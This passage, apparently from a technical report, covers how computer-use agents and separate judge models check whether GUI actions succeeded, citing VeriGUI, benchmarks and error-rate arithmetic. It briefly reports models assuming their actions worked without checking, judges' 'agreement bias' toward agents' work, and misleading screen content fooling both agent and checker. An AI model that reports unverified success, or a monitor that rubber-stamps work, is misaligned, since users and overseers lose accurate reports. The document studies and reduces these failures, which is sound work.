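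These rates are illustrative, and real failures are often not independent. In Cua's tests on Linux, programs built with the GTK3 toolkit ignored every click, drag and scroll that the driver sent by position to a virtual display, but responded to all of them on a real one. When failures cluster, fewer tasks contain an error than the formula predicts for the same average rate, but each affected task has more errors. The first failed check is then a good reason to try a different input method rather than repeat the same one.

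Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly reports a problem for 3% of the inputs that worked, 50 inputs produce an average of 50 × 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 1.5 false alarms. It also catches an average of 50 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.9 real failures, so about 62% of its alarms are false. If each false alarm requires another ten-second look at the screen, the task takes about 15 seconds longer, a modest delay for reducing the risk from 64% to 10%.

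False alarms do far more harm if the agent responds by repeating the input. Without a check, a payment has a 2% chance of silently failing. With the check and automatic repetition, that falls to roughly 0.2%, but there is now about a 3% chance that the payment works, the check reports a problem and the agent pays again. A double payment is then more likely than a missed payment was without the check.

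Checking less often reduces the delay and the number of false alarms. Cua's skill file recommends verifying at checkpoints, such as after a meaningful change and before finishing, rather than after every action. If one check after every ten inputs also caught 90% of the groups that contained a failure, and the agent repaired them completely, the risk of an unrepaired failure over 50 inputs would be about 9%, with an average of 0.12 false alarms. These figures are optimistic, because a single check has to cover the effects of ten inputs, and a missed first click can send the next nine inputs to the wrong place.

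Checkpoints therefore belong just before any step the agent can't reverse, as well as after it. In the customer form, the executor could compare all the fields with the user's request before clicking Save, while a wrong entry is still easy to correct, and then read the record from the database.

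## Models that check the results of their own actions

A developer who knows the customer database can write a postcondition for the phone number, because the number belongs in a known field. But if a user asks an agent to tidy up a presentation in an unfamiliar program, someone would have to write postconditions for every button, menu and dialog the agent might use. Alternatively, a model can look at the screen after each input and judge whether the input worked. This requires no preparation for each application, but the model can be wrong.

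### Asking the model to check each step

The simplest method is to prompt the model to check its actions. Anthropic says Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions without explicitly checking their results" and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step, write down whether the step worked, and try again if it didn't.

For payments and other inputs that the agent must not repeat, the developer can change the instruction so that Claude reports an unclear result instead of trying again.

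Taking a screenshot after every step also adds time. Anthropic describes a faster option in which Claude ends each batch of actions with a screenshot, or the executor attaches one to the last result. Small text may be illegible in a scaled-down screenshot, so the instruction could also tell Claude to zoom in on the phone number before comparing its digits. Anthropic gives no figures with this advice, so it is unclear how many failures the instruction catches.

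### An expectation written before the action

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained a model to check its actions instead of relying on a prompt. Their agent, VeriGUI, operates Android apps from screenshots. At each step, it produces four things:

1. Its reasoning about the current screen.
2. A verdict on the previous action, either `SUCCESS` or `NO_CHANGE`.
3. The next action.
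4. The effect it expects from that action, such as a list of bus routes appearing.

The expected effect then serves as the test at the next step:

verdict(t) = `SUCCESS`, if screen(t) matches expectation(t − 1)

verdict(t) = `NO_CHANGE`, if it does not

VeriGUI writes its own postcondition before it sees the action's result. A model that saw the result first could more easily justify accepting it.

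In one of the training examples, the user wants to play a particular track in an audio app. The agent has waited five seconds, expecting the track to load, but the app still shows the same search page. The correct answer is `NO_CHANGE`, followed by a diagnosis (the track doesn't load without a search) and a new action (typing the track's title).

### Training on artificial failures

Recordings of people using apps contain few failures, so Zhang and colleagues created some. They took the screen from before a recorded action and added a false entry to the agent's history, claiming that it had just performed a different, incorrect action. The screen is unchanged, as it would be after a click that did nothing. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, invented the incorrect actions in these proportions:

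| Artificial mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Coordinates slightly off the target | 30% |
| Wrong type of action, such as a long press instead of a click | 25% |
| Wrong button or field | 20% |
| Waiting when the app needs an input | 15% |
| Clicking where there is nothing to click | 10% |

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce correct answers to a mixture of 70% successes and 30% failures. In the second, it produces six answers to each example, and each answer receives a reward R. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the other five:

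advantage = (R − average R of the six) / standard deviation of the six

The reward has three parts:

R = R_action + 0.5 × R_effect + 0.5 × R_verdict

R_action is +1 if the next action is correct and −1 if it isn't. R_effect measures how closely the expected effect resembles a reference text in meaning, and is zero if the action is wrong. R_verdict depends on the kind of mistake:

- A correct verdict earns +1.
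- Reporting a failure after an action that worked costs 0.5.
- Reporting a success after an action that failed costs 2.

Suppose the previous click failed. An answer that identifies the failure, scores 0.9 for its expected effect and gives the right correction earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.95. An answer that reports success and gives a wrong action gets −1 + 0 − 1 = −2.

The unequal penalties make the model cautious. If q is the probability that the previous action failed, the expected values of R_verdict are:

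reporting success: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q

reporting failure: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.5) = 1.5q − 0.5

The two are equal at q = 1/3. To maximize this part of the reward, the model should report a failure whenever it estimates the probability of one to be above 1/3, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer failures.

### What the VeriGUI tests measured

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns). They tested them on artificial failures made from recordings that they hadn't used for training. The table shows how often each model repeated the failed action and how often it chose the correct one instead:

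| Model | Repeated the failed action | Chose the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the basis of VeriGUI-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the basis of VeriGUI-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |

VeriGUI-7B did something else in the remaining 31.9% of cases. Some of those actions may have been reasonable, because the test accepts only the recorded action.

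Neither column directly measures whether a model detected the failure. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action least often but had the second-lowest recovery rate among the models tested. A correct recovery requires accurate coordinates, which GPT-5.1 produced in only 30.0% of cases on the same recordings. It may have detected many failures and then clicked in the wrong place.

The test also can't measure false alarms, because every case is a failure. A model that always answered `NO_CHANGE` would never give a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues report no separate false alarm rate, a significant omission because their reward tolerates false alarms.

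They did test the parts of the training separately on the 3B model:

| Training | Repeated the failed action | Chose the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| Successes and artificial failures | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| Plus second stage, rewarding only the action | 25.5% | 44.9% |
| Plus second stage, rewarding the action and the verdict | 25.4% | 48.1% |
| Plus second stage, with the full reward | 24.3% | 51.1% |

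Most of the improvement came from including failures in the training examples. Rewarding correct verdicts added 3.2 percentage points to the recovery rate, and rewarding the expected effect added another 3.0. No version kept the failure examples but left out the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show how much the checking step itself contributes.

To test whole tasks, the researchers simulated an app from recordings. A correct action led to the next recorded screen, and a wrong one left the screen unchanged. VeriGUI-3B completed 16.7% of the tasks and VeriGUI-7B 23.5%, compared with 0% and 10.6% for the models they were based on. The two VeriGUI models completed 13.3% and 16.7% of the tasks without a mistake, and the remaining 3.4 and 6.8 points came from tasks in which they recovered from one or more mistakes. No model completed more than 6% of the tasks that required nine or more steps.

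VeriGUI also improved on its base models in live apps, where failures don't always leave the screen unchanged. On AndroidWorld, the 7B version completed 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 14.9% for its base model. Zhang and colleagues left UI-TARS-7B out of this comparison. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 33.0% on the same benchmark, although the test conditions may have differed.

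Checking made VeriGUI's answers about 45% longer per step. The 7B version took an average of 14.6 seconds per task, compared with 11.3 for its base model. But it generated slightly fewer tokens per task because it escaped from loops sooner.

VeriGUI's main limitation is the assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a study in which timeouts after repeated useless actions made up 72.3% of failures. But clicking Delete instead of Save changes the screen, and they acknowledge that their robustness test doesn't cover unintended navigation, partial changes or crashes. The assumption also fails when an input works but takes effect slowly, and VeriGUI might then repeat the input.

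### How often models misjudge a single action

Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether models can judge an action. They showed models 1,206 pairs of screenshots from Android apps, taken before and after an action, and asked whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. About half of the stated purposes were correct, and the rest belonged to different actions. Human reviewers checked the test cases.

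| Model | Failures accepted as successes | Successes reported as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.9% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.6% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.9% | 25.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after ordinary screen training | 78.5% | 5.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after screen training with checking exercises | 6.5% | 18.4% |

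The last three rows show that a model can get better at operating screens while getting worse at noticing failures. After ordinary screen training, which teaches a model to find buttons and describe interfaces, InternVL2.5-8B accepted more than three quarters of the failures. It accepted fewer after the researchers added exercises in judging actions.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, would raise many false alarms in normal use. If an agent sent 50 inputs and 2% of them failed, then at the error rates in the table, Gemini would catch an average of 0.88 failures and raise an average of 5.7 false alarms, so about 87% of its alarms would be false. The companies have since released newer models, which may well do better. The failures in the test were artificial, since each action had worked and only its stated purpose was wrong.

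In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on the model GUI-Owl-32B attempt 361 OSWorld tasks on a Linux desktop, then checked by hand whether it had judged each of its steps correctly. Its judgments were 80.39% accurate on average, so it misjudged almost one step in five. They don't divide these errors into missed failures and false alarms.

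The researchers attributed 61 of the agent's 223 failed tasks to a wrong verdict. In 43 of these, the model misidentified what had changed on the screen, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Wrong verdicts were particularly common in spreadsheet tasks, where they accounted for 23 of 37 failures. A change can be as small as a cursor moving by one letter. In one case, the target cell looked right, but the action had also damaged other parts of the sheet.

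People also find it hard to judge an agent's steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that automatic judgements agree less with human labels on how an agent worked than on whether it completed the task. The paper attributes this to process judgements being more subjective, so some of a judge's apparent errors may be disagreements over an unclear step.

CUAStepBench, a newer test set from *SeekJudge* (2026), labels every step an agent carried out. It covers 177 applications, according to *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026). SeekJudge's judge classifies each step using a timeline of the whole task, which is useful for training, but an executor deciding whether to send the next input doesn't have the later part of that timeline.

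### When the same mistake affects the action and the check

A model that misreads the screen when it acts may misread it in the same way when it checks the result. For example, an agent might mistake the fax number field for the phone number field and type the new number there. If it misidentifies the field again when it checks a screenshot, the digits will match and it will miss the error.

The probability that a wrong input goes unnoticed is:

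P(unnoticed) = P(wrong input) × P(accepted | wrong input)

If 2% of inputs are wrong and the check accepts 12% of the wrong ones, 0.24% of all inputs go wrong unnoticed. If the repeated misreading makes the check accept 60% of them, that rises to 1.2%, five times as many. The 60% is only an illustration, but Wu and colleagues' error rates could be too low for a model that checks itself, because the models in their test judged actions they hadn't chosen.

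Models also tend to judge agents' work too favorably. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias. They found it in many models, and giving a model more computing time to judge didn't remove the bias.

Misleading content on the screen can deceive the model both when it acts and when it checks the result, just as it can deceive both an agent and a judge that reviews the agent's actions beforehand. The tests by Zhang, Wu, Ma and their colleagues measured ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how a checking model would perform against an attacker.

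### Making the check more independent

Developers can have a separate model check the results. In *OS-Themis* (2026), the checking model is instructed to treat the agent's reasoning as an explanation of what it intended but not as proof, to base its verdict on visible evidence, and to answer "uncertain" if it doesn't have enough. A separate model doesn't inherit the agent's earlier reasoning, but it may have learned similar habits from similar training data, and it still sees the same misleading page. None of these studies compares an agent's verdicts on its own inputs with another model's verdicts on the same inputs, so the benefit of separation alone remains unmeasured.

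Better evidence supports having the model state an expectation first. Andrade and colleagues asked a model to describe what good performance would look like before it evaluated an agent's work, which improved its detection of failures by 25 percentage points and its accuracy by 14 points. The model judged whole tasks, so the gain could be different for a single click. VeriGUI's 3.0-point gain from rewarding expected effects is closer to the single-action case, but it measures recovery rather than the accuracy of the verdict.

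An expectation can also bias what the model sees. Ma and colleagues therefore keep it out of the first part of their check, which works as follows:

1. A program compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the areas that changed. It also marks where the agent clicked.
2. The model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock. It knows that the agent clicked at 519, 232 but not why.
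3. The model learns what the click was meant to do and decides whether the remaining changes show that it worked.

This method raised the average accuracy of the verdicts from 80.39% to 87.50% and reduced the number of tasks that failed because of wrong verdicts from 61 to 27. Across four models, it increased the share of OSWorld tasks the agents completed by an average of 5.94 percentage points, but tasks took 15.8% longer.

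The method worked best with both parts. In tests with GUI-Owl-32B, the boxes alone raised the completion rate by 0.27 points, describing the changes before judging them raised it by 4.25, and the two together raised it by 6.97. Revealing the purpose of the click in step 2 lowered the rate by 1.38 points. That difference is small, but it supports recording the expectation before the action, describing the changes without referring to it, and only then comparing the two.

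The result of a check also depends on how the instructions are worded. Ma and colleagues tell their model to treat an adjusted value as a success if it is "very close to the target", which suits the brightness of a photo but not a phone number. The instructions in *EchoPath* (2026) are stricter about text and tell the model to look for missing or extra characters and signs of unsaved changes. EchoPath also treats an unchanged screen as a sign that the step is blocked, while Ma and colleagues allow the model to assume success in rare cases, such as after choosing a colour before drawing. If the screen doesn't change after a click on Save, reporting the result as "unknown" would be safer than assuming the click was blocked or succeeded.

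Structured evidence doesn't have to come from the screen. EchoPath's checker can accept a record of a completed download, for instance. *VeriCUA* (2026) goes further and has a model inspect the application before it writes checks for the task. The paper compares this with a model that judges screenshots and with checks that a model generates without inspecting the application first:

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Failed tasks accepted as successes |
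|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Judging screenshots | 78.4% | 15.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated checks | 82.4% | 16.9% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | Judging screenshots | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| OSWorld | Generated checks | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% |

These figures, which are for whole tasks, suggest that a model can write some of the postconditions that developers don't have time to write, but that it should inspect the application first. VeriCUA can also leave a task undecided if the evidence is insufficient or repeated checks disagree. It did so on 18% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks, and was 95.1% and 88.7% accurate on the rest. An executor could pass the undecided tasks to a person.

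Fixed checks can replace the model's judgment wherever the result is available as data. In Wu and colleagues' training environment, a program read the phone's settings and databases, and a model judged tasks that left no such record. The earlier results for SenseAct, which also combines fixed rules with a model, support dividing the work this way.

The executor should rely less on the model's judgement of whether an action succeeded when a mistake would do more harm. If the agent opens the wrong menu and the model reports success, the error usually leads to a few extra steps, so the executor can accept the model's judgement. For a payment or deletion, the executor also needs evidence from the application's own records.
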